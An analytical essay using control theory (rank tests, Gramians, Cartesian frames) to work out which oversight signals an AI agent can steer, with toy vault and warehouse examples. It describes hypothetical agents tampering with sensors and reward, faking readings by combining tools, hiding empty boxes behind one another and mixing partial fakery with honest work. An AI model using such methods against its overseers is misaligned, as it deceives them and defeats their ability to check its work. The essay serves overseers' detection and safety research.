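# Which oversight signals an AI agent can steer: an analysis through controllability

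## What it means for an agent to steer an oversight signal

People who use an AI system rarely see everything it does, so they judge it by signals such as a sensor reading, a test result, a log file or a reviewer's rating. An AI system that acts in the world can often change those signals, sometimes by doing the work well and sometimes without doing it. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has exact tools for working out what a given set of actions can change and how much effort that takes. Engineers developed these tools for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, but the mathematics can also apply to a camera feed or a reward.

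*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a standard illustration of the problem, an imaginary vault where an AI controls sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so the AI chooses the actions. It uses a learned predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge samples of predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search picks actions whose predicted footage the model rates highly. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some that score well keep the diamond in place, but others let it be stolen and leave a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it has gone.

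The AI can deceive the owner without intending to, because the search ranks plans by the footage they lead to, and a plan that fakes the footage can rank as high as one that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more cameras, perhaps watching one another, but do not want to rely on this. It may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in an unstable position. Since the predictor forecast the footage correctly, they argue, it must in some sense represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room, and they want a training method that makes it report this. Another approach is to study the channel between the AI's actions and the owner's screen, without examining the AI's internals.

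The agent is the AI system that chooses the actions. The overseer is the person, institution or program that judges the agent, and an oversight signal is any quantity the overseer reads to do so. The outcome is the fact about the world that the overseer wants to learn from the signal. In the vault, the signal is the camera picture and the outcome is whether the diamond is there. An agent steers a signal when it moves the signal to a chosen value through its actions. Steering is not necessarily bad, since an agent that locks out a thief also steers the picture. Tampering is narrower. An agent tampers when it steers a signal by a route that does not pass through the outcome. Leaving a fake diamond counts as tampering even though the camera works perfectly and shows exactly what stands in front of it, because the picture no longer depends on where the real diamond is. *Benchmarks for measurement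 tampering detection* calls a case a "real positive" when all the measurements come out good because of the outcome, and a "fake positive" when they come out good because of tampering.

Where the agent intervenes also matters. In sensor tampering it corrupts the information that the overseer (or the overseer's scoring program) receives. An example is a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, which comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Reward tampering, in the narrow sense, leaves the sensors alone and changes how readings turn into a reward, the number that the agent's training or planning tries to raise. The agent might rewrite the scoring program, or skew the human feedback that trains it. (Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" as the umbrella term for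 both.)

Exploiting a badly chosen measure is a different problem, because it can happen even when every instrument works correctly. Suppose the owner scores the vault by whether the diamond is inside, and the agent permanently bricks up the door. The reading is accurate and the diamond is safe, but the owner can never take it out. The owner chose the wrong outcome to measure, and an analysis of which signals the agent can reach, and by what route, will not catch that mistake.

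### States, inputs and outputs

Control theory describes a system with three lists of numbers. The state, x, holds everything about the present that one needs in order to predict the future, given what the controller does next. The input, u, is what the controller chooses. The output, y, is what somebody measures. In the simplest useful model, which is linear and moves in discrete steps of time t, two equations connect them:

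x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes without inputs, B describes how the inputs change it, and C describes how the measurements depend on it. For oversight, u is the agent's actions and y is the set of oversight signals. The state has to include the condition of the sensors as well as the outcome, because the agent may be able to act on either. Leaving the sensors out of the model means assuming that nobody can tamper with them.

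A vault with invented numbers makes this concrete. Replace the camera with a display that shows a single security score. Let x₁ be how secure the diamond really is, which is the outcome, and let x₂ be an error in the display. The agent can put effort into guarding, u₁, or into the display, u₂. One step is an hour:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + 0.5u₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

Security lapses by half each hour unless the agent renews it, whereas an error in the display persists, like a photograph taped over a lens. Effort on the display is half as effective as effort on guarding. Suppose both parts of the state start at zero and the overseer hopes to see a score of 1. The agent can make the display read 1 by setting u₁ = 1, which secures the diamond, or by setting u₂ = 2, which leaves it unprotected.

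The reachable set contains all the values that some allowed sequence of actions can produce within a given time. Suppose each kind of effort must lie between 0 and 1 in any hour. Guarding alone can then bring the display to anything from 0 to 1 after one hour and from 0 to 1.5 after two. Tampering alone covers 0 to 0.5 after one hour and 0 to 1 after two. The effects of tampering accumulate, so it can reach 2 after four hours. Guarding alone never reaches 2, because lapses increasingly offset the effort. In this vault, a score of 2 or more therefore proves tampering, and the overseer could work this out before the agent acts.

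Rudolf Kalman, an engineer and mathematician, introduced the concept of controllability around 1960. A system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time, with no limit on the size of the inputs. Output controllability requires only that inputs can bring the measured outputs to any chosen values. Tampering is possible when an agent can control the outputs without controlling the underlying state. With no limit on its size, u₂ alone can set the display to any number, so it gives complete output controllability, but it has no effect on the diamond's security. For larger systems, a rank test on the matrices can establish whether each property holds without a search through action sequences.

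Kalman paired controllability with observability. A system is observable if its outputs, together with knowledge of its inputs, are enough to determine the state it started from. A single score of 1 does not determine the state, because any x₁ and x₂ that add up to 1 would produce it. If the agent does nothing for the next hour, a second reading separates an honest score, which falls to 0.5, from a faked one, which stays at 1. But this works only if the overseer knows that the agent did nothing. An agent that keeps acting unseen can set u₂ = −1, which brings the faked score down to 0.5 as well and makes its record match the honest one.

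The linear model is only a first approximation, since no real agent or camera is linear and no overseer has the matrices A, B and C for one. It is useful mostly because it lets us work out which states an agent can reach and how much effort that takes.

### Two meanings of "controllability"

Much writing about AI uses "controllability" to mean something close to the opposite, which is people's ability to control the AI. *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026), which argues that alignment alone will not make AI safe, calls a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful when they don't intervene.

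*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes that arrangement for an AI agent that an intelligence agency uses to flag bomb threats in conversations. Human controllers sample flagged and unflagged messages and compare the agent's flags with information from other sources. If they dislike what they find, they can upgrade the agent. One of the failure scenarios involves deception through the sensor, the part of the loop that returns information to the controllers.

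In the analysis of oversight signals, the agent is the controller, and it controls the overseer's readings. This is the same loop through which people control the agent, followed from the agent's actions to the overseer's screen. The agent's control over the readings and people's control over the agent tend to work against each other. People usually order an agent to stop after seeing a bad reading, so an agent with wide control over the readings is, other things equal, harder to stop.

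Research applying control theory to AI has mostly treated people as the controllers. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) treat a generative model as a set of nested dynamical systems and ask how engineers can correct it through feedback while it runs. The outermost system is the model's exchange with the world, in which the model emits an action, the environment responds, and the response becomes the model's next input. An agent that steered its overseer's signals would do so through this exchange, but the paper is about steering the model.

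*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper, makes the general case for this approach, arguing that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier objects that too many of the field's results are observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare, and that nobody has a clear account of how safety measures at different levels interact. The paper proposes a stack of ten layers, from computer hardware up to social institutions, with the measurements and controls available at each. In a toy model linking two of the layers, a training process adjusts a model's weights, and a noisy score, such as toxicity, depends linearly on those weights. The controller uses the score to estimate the weights and keep the model's behaviour near a target.

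One of the main objections Perrier addresses is that modern AI systems are too large and too nonlinear for control theory. Perrier replies that control theory has tools for uncertain and partly modelled systems, and that even an approximate model can yield useful bounds. This seems fair, although the bounds will be more useful in some cases than in others. Another objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Perrier answers that this is a problem for every method based on optimisation, and that control theory at least has techniques for worst-case and adversarial conditions.

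That second answer is incomplete. In the toy model, the score differs from the truth only through random noise, which averaging can reduce, but averaging does not correct an error that the agent chooses. Worst-case methods allow for a hostile disturbance, but somebody must first specify what the disturbance can reach. For oversight signals, that means treating the agent as the controller and the overseer's readings as the outputs. The mathematics of what a controller can reach, and with how much effort, comes from control theory, and the account of tampering comes from AI research, but no established literature combines the two.

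### Why a signal out of reach is not the answer

If tampering is the worry, the best signal might seem to be one that the agent cannot touch. A rain gauge on the roof of the vault would qualify, and it would be useless for judging the agent. The reason is a line of probability. Write π for the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and suppose that the agent has no influence on the signal y. Then y is just as probable under a careful policy as under a careless one, P(y | π) equals P(y), and Bayes' rule gives

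P(π | y) = P(y | π)P(π) / P(y) = P(π)

Whatever the overseer believed about the agent before looking at the gauge, the overseer should believe afterwards.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that supports the same point. The paper defines an agent's plasticity as how far its observations can influence its actions, and its empowerment as how far its actions can influence what it later observes. It proves that an agent's plasticity is identical to the empowerment of its environment. The theorem is not about oversight, but it treats agent and environment symmetrically, so we can treat the overseer as the agent and the AI as part of the overseer's environment. The environment can then influence the overseer to the same degree that the overseer can respond to evidence, and removing that influence entirely would also cut the overseer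 off from the evidence.

The argument covers a signal that the overseer reads in isolation. A signal outside an agent's influence can still be worth having alongside others, a result known as the informativeness principle, which Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell published independently in 1979. The Nobel Prize (2018) summary of the 2016 economics award explains it with a manager whose decisions affect her own firm's share price but not the prices of other firms. Her pay should depend on both, because a contract tied only to her own firm's price rewards her for good luck and punishes her for bad. In the invented vault, suppose that a hot day adds 0.5 to the display. A thermometer then lets the overseer correct a score of 1.5 to 1. The agent cannot corrupt this correction, provided that the thermometer is out of its reach.

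Now take the other extreme, a signal that the agent can write as it pleases, such as a log file that it can edit for nothing. A careless agent can produce as clean a log as a careful one, so a clean log is weak evidence of care. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a theoretical paper on how agents sense and act, makes a similar point about an agent's own observations: writing an observation directly gives poor evidence about the world. Csaky therefore singles out the control over observations that runs through a change in the state of the environment, in the order

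actions → state → observation

with no bypass. When that holds, an observation cannot carry more information about the actions than the state does.

Carrying this over to an overseer takes one change. Csaky's middle term is the state of the whole environment, and a photograph in front of the lens is part of the environment. An agent that puts one there has acted on the state, and the camera has faithfully recorded it, so the condition holds and the overseer is still wrong about the diamond. Everitt and colleagues noticed the same difficulty, which is why their definition of sensor tampering refers only to those features of the state that matter for the task. For oversight the middle term has to be the outcome:

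actions → outcome → signal

The overseer needs a signal that the agent can change only by changing the outcome. In the invented vault, this would mean cutting the agent's access to the display, so that the coefficient of u₂ drops from 0.5 to 0. If we started again from zero, the score would then equal the diamond's real security, and the agent could raise it only by guarding the diamond.

Overseers will seldom be able to block every route except the honest one. A weaker requirement is that the other routes be harder than the honest one. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* lists this among its possible approaches, using redundant sensors and deliberate attempts to break them to make tampering harder than the task itself. The post expresses reservations about relying on this approach. If the most capable AI systems would tamper with their sensors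 given the chance, and only a balance of physical power prevents them, one mistaken assumption about that balance could be enough to make the approach fail.

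## Finding which signals the agent's actions can reach

To make the dishonest routes to a good reading harder than the honest one, an overseer has to know what those routes are. The overseer first lists the inputs, states, signals and outcome, then draws an arrow from each item to whatever it directly influences. The simplest tests of this diagram only involve following the arrows. If the overseer also knows how strong the influences are, matrix tests give more precise answers.

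### Four lists for a warehouse

In a hypothetical warehouse, an AI agent directs the robots that store machine parts, and the overseer wants to know how many parts are on the shelves. A camera system counts them every hour. A scale under the floor weighs the shelves and converts the weight into a number of parts, and a thermometer hangs outside the door.

The warehouse has three states. The number of parts stored, v, is the outcome. The camera's bias, b, is the number of parts it counts that do not exist. The outdoor temperature, w, is in degrees above the seasonal average. The agent can put effort into storing parts, u₁, or into the camera's bias, u₂, which it raises by shelving empty boxes that the camera mistakes for parts. One step is an hour:

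v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.5u₁(t)

b(t+1) = b(t) + u₂(t)

w(t+1) = 0.9w(t)

The overseer reads three signals:

camera = v + b

floor scale = v + 0.1b

thermometer = w

A unit of effort stores half a part or places one empty box, so boxes are the easier way to raise the camera's count. They add little to the scale's reading, because an empty box weighs a tenth as much as a part. Parts and boxes stay where the robots leave them, but the temperature drifts back to average whatever anyone does.

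The owner bought the system with u₁ in mind. Nobody meant the agent to have u₂, so a list of inputs based on the agent's job description would leave it out. The overseer can catch more inputs by starting from the signals and asking, for each reading, what could change it besides the outcome. If the agent works through software, the answers may include files it can write to, messages it can send to a reviewer, and when it chooses to act. A cautious default is to assume that every sensor has its own bias and an input that moves that bias, and to cross out the input only when somebody can name what stops the agent from using it. Suppose the overseer has done this for the scale, which sits under a sealed floor.

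### Following the arrows

The drawing for the warehouse is small:

u₁ → v → camera and floor scale

u₂ → b → camera and floor scale

w → thermometer

Each state also has an arrow to itself because its next value depends on its present one. No path leads from either input to the thermometer, so it is exogenous, meaning that the agent cannot influence it. The camera and the scale each have paths from both inputs.

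To check for tampering, the overseer deletes the outcome, v, from the drawing and looks for paths that remain from the agent's inputs to the signals. If an input still reaches a signal, the agent can affect that signal without going through the outcome. Here, u₂ still reaches the camera and the scale through b, so both are open to tampering. If no path to a signal had remained, that signal could have carried only information about the outcome, though the information might be out of date, as when the robots remove the parts just after a count.

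These answers depend only on the drawing being complete, and they require neither coefficients nor a linear system. Path lengths are also useful. *Finding Conditions for Target Controllability under Christmas Trees* (2025) uses them to study which chosen parts of a network an input can control. In a model that moves in steps, the shortest path from an input to a signal gives the earliest time an action can affect that signal, so the agent cannot have caused any earlier change.

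A path shows that the agent can influence a signal, but not that it can move two things separately, which faking requires. Structural controllability, a theory that C.-T. Lin introduced in the 1970s, can partly answer that second question without any coefficients. It treats every arrow as having some unknown nonzero strength. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) explains Lin's theorem that, for almost all arrow strengths, the inputs can control the whole system unless the graph contains a node that no input can reach or a dilation. A dilation is a group of nodes that receives arrows from fewer nodes than it contains.

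Their example of a dilation is a star in which a hub feeds two outer nodes and the controller drives only the hub. The outer nodes then rise and fall in a fixed proportion, whatever the input. An engineer would see this as a failure of control, but it may be exactly what an overseer needs. If one outer node is the outcome and the other is the signal, the agent cannot move the signal without moving the outcome in proportion. A tampering input adds an arrow that reaches only the signal, which lets the agent change the signal without changing the outcome.

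Building on Lin's theorem, *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) finds the smallest set of nodes that a controller must drive independently to guide an entire network. The method picks as many arrows as possible such that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Each node that no chosen arrow points to needs its own input, and if there are no such nodes, one input is enough. The number of inputs doesn't measure safety, because an agent that wants to fake some readings doesn't need to control the rest of the network.

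Matching arrows in this way finds dilations but not unreachable nodes, as *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (2026) points out while extending Lin's two checks to networks where several nodes act jointly on another. In the warehouse, every state has an arrow to itself, so the method leaves no node unmatched and returns a count of one, even though an input that acts only on the shelves can never change the weather.

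Arrows from a node to itself also cause a subtler error. Suppose the agent had a single lever, and each pull stored half a part and put up one empty box. Then b would always equal 2v, but Lin's rules would imply that the agent could set v and b independently, since the lever reaches both and the self-arrows remove the dilation. The theorem holds for almost all arrow strengths, but this case is an exception because both self-arrows have a strength of exactly 1. Such exceptions are not rare in practice, since anything that stays where somebody put it has a self-arrow of 1. If a tenth of the boxes collapsed every hour, the agent could set v and b independently by timing its pulls.

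Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) criticised how network scientists had applied structural controllability. Liu and Barabási credit them, among others, with finding that a single input can control a linear network of any size if every node has an arrow to itself whose strength is free. Liu and Barabási treat this as a reason to doubt the assumption that the strengths are independent. For oversight, the arrows are most reliable when they show that a route does not exist. Whether the agent can use two existing routes separately depends on the coefficients.

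### From arrows to numbers

Suppose that the overseer knows the matrices A, B and C, and that the state starts at zero. After one hour the state is Bu(0), after two it is ABu(0) + Bu(1), and so on. Every state the agent can reach is therefore a combination of the columns of

R = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

where n is the number of state variables. Further powers of A add no new directions. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that remain after striking out any that are combinations of the others, and it equals the number of independent directions among the columns. Kalman's test is that the system is controllable if and only if R has rank n. The warehouse has three state variables and its R has rank 2, because neither input ever puts anything in the temperature row.

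The overseer reads signals, so the more relevant matrix is

CR = [CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B]

The system is output controllable if and only if this matrix has full row rank, meaning that none of its rows is a combination of the others (*Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, 2025). *Optimal trajectory tracking* (2016) derives this condition by treating the matrix as a map from the controller's inputs to the final readings. The controller can produce any set of readings only if the map covers every possible set. The condition dates from 1960, according to *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (2024), which also shows that a popular alternative based on eigenvalues gives wrong answers for some systems when applied to outputs.

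In the warehouse, parts and boxes carry over unchanged from hour to hour, so each later block of R repeats the first and the overseer needs only CB. The table shows how much one unit of each input adds to each signal and, in the last row, to the outcome.

| | Storing, u₁ | Empty boxes, u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.5 | 1 |
| Floor scale | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Thermometer | 0 | 0 |
| Parts stored (outcome) | 0.5 | 0 |

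Neither of the first two rows is a multiple of the other, so they have rank 2 and the agent can steer the camera and scale readings independently. For example, to make the camera read 10 and the scale 5.5, it stores five parts and puts up five boxes. The thermometer's row is all zeros, as expected from the missing path.

Output controllability concerns readings at a single moment. *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) favors a stronger property, the ability to make the outputs follow a chosen curve over time. The agent has this ability here too, since it can use boxes alone to make the camera's hourly log match the one honest work would have produced. Keeping the log therefore does not help an overseer who has only the camera and an exact model like this one, although real tampering may leave traces in a series of readings.

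### Can the readings be right while the stock is wrong?

Whether an agent can escape oversight depends on whether two plans can produce the same readings but different outcomes. Being able to set both instruments to any values is not enough, because the agent still has to store ten parts to make both read 10.

The overseer can settle this with a small extension of the rank test. Let H be the row that picks out the outcome, so that v = Hx. The overseer computes the rank of CR, then the rank of the matrix formed by adding HR as a row below CR.

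If the two ranks are equal, the outcome's row is a combination of the signals' rows, so a fixed formula recovers the outcome from the signals, whatever the agent did. If adding the outcome raises the rank, some plan changes the outcome without changing any signal. The agent can subtract a scaled copy of that plan from an honest one to get a plan that produces all the honest readings but leaves the outcome unchanged. We can call this full faking.

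The camera alone fails the test. Its row is (0.5, 1), and appending the outcome's row, (0.5, 0), raises the rank from 1 to 2. Storing ten parts while removing ten boxes would leave the camera's count unchanged. Subtracting this combined plan from an honest plan to store ten parts gives a plan that adds ten boxes and stores no parts, yet the camera still reads 10.

The camera and the scale together pass. Their rows already have rank 2, and the outcome's row adds nothing new. The formula is

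v = (10 × scale − camera) / 9

With ten empty boxes, the camera reads 10 and the scale reads 1, so the formula gives 0. With ten real parts, both read 10 and the formula gives 10. The agent can still put up empty boxes, and the scale doesn't help an overseer who approves the work on the camera's count alone.

Now suppose that the agent can also put sand in the boxes, which it can do without getting under the sealed floor. Let s be the weight of the sand, measured in parts, with s(t+1) = s(t) + u₃(t), so that the scale reads v + 0.1b + s. Adding the outcome now raises the rank from 2 to 3. If ten boxes together hold sand that weighs as much as nine parts, both instruments read 10 even though there are no parts in stock.

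| Signals | Ways of tampering | Rank of the signals | Rank with the outcome added | Do the signals fix the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Boxes | 0 | 1 | No |
| Camera | Boxes | 1 | 2 | No |
| Scale | Boxes | 1 | 2 | No |
| Camera and scale | Boxes | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Camera and scale | Boxes and sand | 2 | 3 | No |

Each action adds a pair of amounts to the camera and scale readings: (1, 1) for a stored part, (1, 0.1) for an empty box, and (0, 1) for a part's weight of sand. The agent can fully fake honest work exactly when some combination of tampering actions adds the same amounts as the honest work would. Neither boxes nor sand alone can do this, but a box with 0.9 of a part's weight in sand can. An overseer who reviews the agent's tools one at a time could approve each of them and still miss the combination.

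By the same reasoning, extra sensors do not help if the agent can change each sensor's reading separately without changing the outcome. It can then produce any set of readings by tampering, however many sensors there are. Christiano and colleagues are reluctant to rely on more cameras, and this result makes their concern more precise by showing that another camera helps only if the agent cannot fool it independently of the others.

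Control theorists already have a test of almost this form. *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) studies functional observability, the ability to work out a chosen function of the state without working out the whole state. Its test also stacks that function under a matrix built from the outputs and checks whether the rank stays the same. But the paper assumes that the observer knows the inputs, and an overseer usually does not know what the agent did. The test for faking therefore replaces that matrix with one that covers everything the agent's inputs can produce.

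The difference matters even in the vault with the single display. This vault meets the condition of Montanari and colleagues but fails the test for faking, because adding the outcome raises the rank from 1 to 2.

A rank is a yes-or-no answer, and it can hide how close the call was. If an empty box weighed 0.99 of a part, the camera and the scale would still pass, but the formula would become

v = (scale − 0.99 × camera) / 0.01

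and an error of a tenth of a part on the scale would shift the estimate by ten parts. In large networks the calculation is itself fragile. Liu and Barabási note that high powers of A can produce enormous or minute entries, which make the computed rank sensitive to rounding.

The test also doesn't account for limits on what the agent can do. The camera and the scale could show any pair of values only if the agent could shelve a negative number of boxes. With real boxes and parts, a camera reading of 10 limits the scale reading to between 1 and 10. Rank also doesn't measure how much effort the agent needs, which requires a different matrix, the controllability Gramian.

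### Control without equations

Few overseers have equations for their agents, but *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines control using only a table. Each row is one of the agent's options, each column is a possible state of its environment, and each cell is the world that results. The agent can ensure a property if at least one row has the property in every cell, and it can prevent the property if at least one row has it in no cell. The agent controls the property if it can do both.

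In one of Garrabrant's examples, the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because every world in the row for carrying one includes it and no world in the other row does. It does not control the rain, because both rows contain a rainy world and a sunny one.

For the warehouse, let the environment decide whether a lorry delivers the parts on time.

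| | Lorry arrives | Lorry is late |
|---|---|---|
| Store the parts | Parts in stock, camera shows stock | No parts, camera shows none |
| Put up empty boxes | No parts, camera shows stock | No parts, camera shows stock |
| Do nothing | No parts, camera shows none | No parts, camera shows none |

The agent controls the signal, which is what the camera shows. Putting up boxes ensures that the camera shows stock, and doing nothing ensures that it doesn't. The agent does not control the outcome, which is whether there are parts in stock, because no row has parts in stock when the lorry is late. It does control whether the signal is accurate, because the camera is right in both cells of the top row and wrong in both cells of the middle row.

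The stacked test has a counterpart here. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, describe how to pass from a detailed set of possible worlds to a coarser one by merging worlds that the coarser description does not distinguish. An overseer's signals merge worlds in the same way. Full faking is possible when the signals merge a world that has parts with a world that has none. The camera merges the top left cell with both cells in the middle row. Adding the scale separates the top left cell from the other two, since the boxes are light, but a fourth row for boxes with sand would undo the separation. These results match those of the rank test and don't require knowing the exact weight of a box.

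Each row can stand for a whole policy, so the agent's available rows depend on what it knows. If it learns about the lorry before it acts, it gains a row in which it stores the parts when they come and puts up boxes when they do not. The camera then always shows stock, which may be correct most of the time. An overseer who spot-checked the shelves on days when the parts came would find nothing wrong. In Garrabrant's example, an agent that sees the weather first likewise gains control over whether its umbrella matches the rain.

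Judging options separately also gives wrong answers in frames. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, a later post in the series that introduced the framework, originally claimed that an agent free to choose between two sets of options controls only what it could control with one set or the other. A reader replied with two small tables where the agent controls nothing in either one but gains control when it can choose from both, and the author deleted the claim. In the warehouse, one tool might only be able to make the camera show stock, and another only to make it show none. With just one of these tools, the agent must leave the other reading to chance, but with both it controls the camera completely.

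The definition of control is so strict that it can falsely reassure an overseer. Garrabrant adds a column to the umbrella table in which a meteor strikes before the agent exists. Every row now contains the same meteor world, so the agent can neither ensure a property that excludes that world nor prevent one that includes it, and therefore controls nothing. In the warehouse, a remote chance of a power cut would also leave the agent with no control by this definition, even if it could fool the camera on every ordinary day. The framework does not yet include probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as future work. In the meantime, the overseer can explicitly assume that the power stays on and ask what the agent controls in that case.

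### The input that nobody listed

All of these methods take the list of inputs as given. Liu and Barabási stress that analyzing structural controllability doesn't require knowing how strong each connection is, but does require an accurate map of which connections exist. Such maps are often poor; they cite estimates that the available maps of protein interactions in human cells cover less than 20% of the potential interactions. Nobody has a comparable figure for the ways an AI agent can affect its overseer's readings, and a capable agent may find some that its overseer has not thought of.

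Leaving out one of the agent's inputs can turn a fail into a pass, but never a pass into a fail. This is because two plans that produce the same readings and different outcomes still do so after the agent gains a new input. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves the matching result for tables: adding options for the agent never removes anything from what it can ensure, prevent or control. A finding that the agent can fake the readings therefore holds whatever is later discovered about its abilities, provided that the inputs already on the list are real. A finding that it cannot fake them could be overturned by an input missing from the list.

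A coarse model can also hide an input. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the statistician Leonard Savage's concern that the decision that looks best in a simplified model may not be best in a more detailed one. A model of the warehouse that has only "boxes" cannot distinguish an empty box from one full of sand. The overseer sealed the floor and crossed out the scale's input, but the agent could still use the route through the boxes.

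A linear approximation can also miss signals that the agent can reach. A linear model of a parked car's small movements around its present position would put the space beside it out of reach, because the car cannot move sideways, yet drivers get there by steering back and forth. An agent might likewise reach a reading through a sequence of actions when no single action moves the reading in that direction. Liu and Barabási report that general tests of controllability for nonlinear systems have proved too ambitious, and that researchers usually test weaker properties instead. A deficient rank in a linear approximation does not prove that a signal in a nonlinear system is out of reach, though a missing path in a complete drawing of the system still does.

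As a precaution, the overseer can add a hypothetical input to each sensor in turn and repeat the stacked test. In the version of the warehouse without sand, a separate input on either the camera or the scale makes the pair fail. The overseer can then look for real actions with that effect, and one is easy to find because the equations assume that the camera sees every box. Without using any sand, the agent can put nine empty boxes behind a tenth, so that the camera counts one part and the scale registers the weight of one part.

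## Working out what it costs to fake a reading

A rank test can show that an agent can fake a reading, but not how long that would take. In the warehouse, the camera and the floor scale each fail the test for faking when used alone, but the agent needs one empty box to fake a part on the camera and ten to fake one on the scale.

*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) objects to yes-or-no controllability for this reason. It gives the example of a chain in which the controller drives only the first node and each node passes half its value to the next. The chain is controllable however long it is. But the input halves at every link, so setting the last of n nodes to 1 takes an input of 2ⁿ⁻¹. Control theorists usually measure effort by energy, the sum of the squared inputs, which here is 4ⁿ⁻¹. That is 262,144 for ten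 nodes and about 275 billion for twenty, so a controller with any realistic limit on energy cannot reach some of the states that the rank test allows.

### The least energy that reaches a state

Suppose that the state starts at zero and the agent has k steps. Write all its inputs in one long column U, with the latest first. The state at the end is x = RU, where R is the matrix from the rank test, now with k blocks instead of n. Usually many different plans U lead to the same state, and we want the one with the least energy. The controllability Gramian is the matrix

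W = RR′ = BB′ + (AB)(AB)′ + … + (Aᵏ⁻¹B)(Aᵏ⁻¹B)′

where the prime means that rows and columns change places. If W has an inverse, the cheapest plan is

U* = R′W⁻¹x

This plan does reach x, because RU* = RR′W⁻¹x = x. To see that nothing cheaper exists, take any other plan that reaches x and call the difference between the two plans Z. Both plans end in the same place, so RZ = 0, and therefore U*′Z = x′W⁻¹RZ = 0. The other plan's energy is then U*′U* + Z′Z, which is larger unless Z is zero. Putting U* into the formula for energy gives the least energy that reaches x:

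E = x′W⁻¹x

An overseer sees readings and not states. Since y = CRU, the same argument works with CR in place of R, and the least energy that produces the readings y is

E = y′(CWC′)⁻¹y

*Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino, 2016) uses this version, in continuous time, to study the control of only part of a network. W doesn't have to be invertible as long as CWC′ is, which is true whenever the system is output controllable.

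The warehouse is a case where W has no inverse. Parts and boxes stay where they are, so each hour adds the same amount, BB′, whose diagonal entries are 0.25 for parts, 1 for boxes and 0 for the temperature. After four hours

W = diag(1, 4, 0)

The zero means that no amount of energy moves the temperature. The other two entries mean that with an energy of 1, the agent can reach any combination of parts and boxes inside an ellipse that extends one part in one direction and two boxes in the other. According to *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015), the energy needed to control a network can vary greatly with the direction in which the controller moves it. For an overseer, the important comparison is between the energy needed to move the system in directions that change the outcome and the energy needed in directions that don't.

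### Earning a reading and faking it

The earning energy is the least energy an agent needs to produce a given reading through the outcome alone, and the faking energy is the least it needs to produce the same reading with the outcome unchanged. The ratio K is the faking energy divided by the earning energy.

Suppose the overseer of the invented warehouse wants the camera's count to go up by 1 within four hours. The honest agent sets u₁ = 0.5 every hour, which stores a quarter of a part each time (the model allows fractions) and costs 4 × 0.5² = 1.0. The dishonest agent sets u₂ = 0.25 every hour, which adds one empty box in total and costs 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Raising the scale's reading by 1 honestly also costs 1.0, but faking it takes ten empty boxes, or 2.5 an hour, and costs 4 × 2.5² = 25.

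Because energy depends on the square of each input, the agent uses the least energy by spreading the work evenly. Storing the whole part in a single hour would require u₁ = 2 and an energy of 4.

An agent does not have to choose between earning a reading and faking it, because it can do some of each. Let s be the share that it earns, e the earning price and f the faking price. A reading of 1 then costs

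es² + f(1 − s)²

This is lowest when es = f(1 − s), which gives

s = f / (e + f) = K / (1 + K)

| | Camera | Floor scale |
|---|---|---|
| Earning price | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faking price | 0.25 | 25 |
| Price ratio K | 0.25 | 25 |
| Energy of the cheapest mixture | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Share of the reading earned | 20% | 96% |

If the camera reads 10, an agent that minimises energy has stored two parts and put up eight empty boxes. If the overseer uses the scale instead and it reads 10, there are about 9.6 parts on the shelves. The scale is a much better signal, but the agent still does some faking even though it takes 25 times as much energy as honest work. If both took the same energy, half of the reading would be fake. For 99% of the reading to be genuine, faking would have to take 99 times as much energy (K = 99), and no finite K would make all of it genuine.

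Faking a small amount costs very little because the cost rises with the square of the amount faked. Faking 1% of the scale's reading costs 25 × 0.01² = 0.0025. It lets the agent skip 1% of the honest work, which saves 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, about eight times as much.

In a related result, Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people who do several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this to AI. The warehouse differs because storing parts and shelving boxes both raise the measured number, so the employer's problem is which one takes less effort, and by how much.

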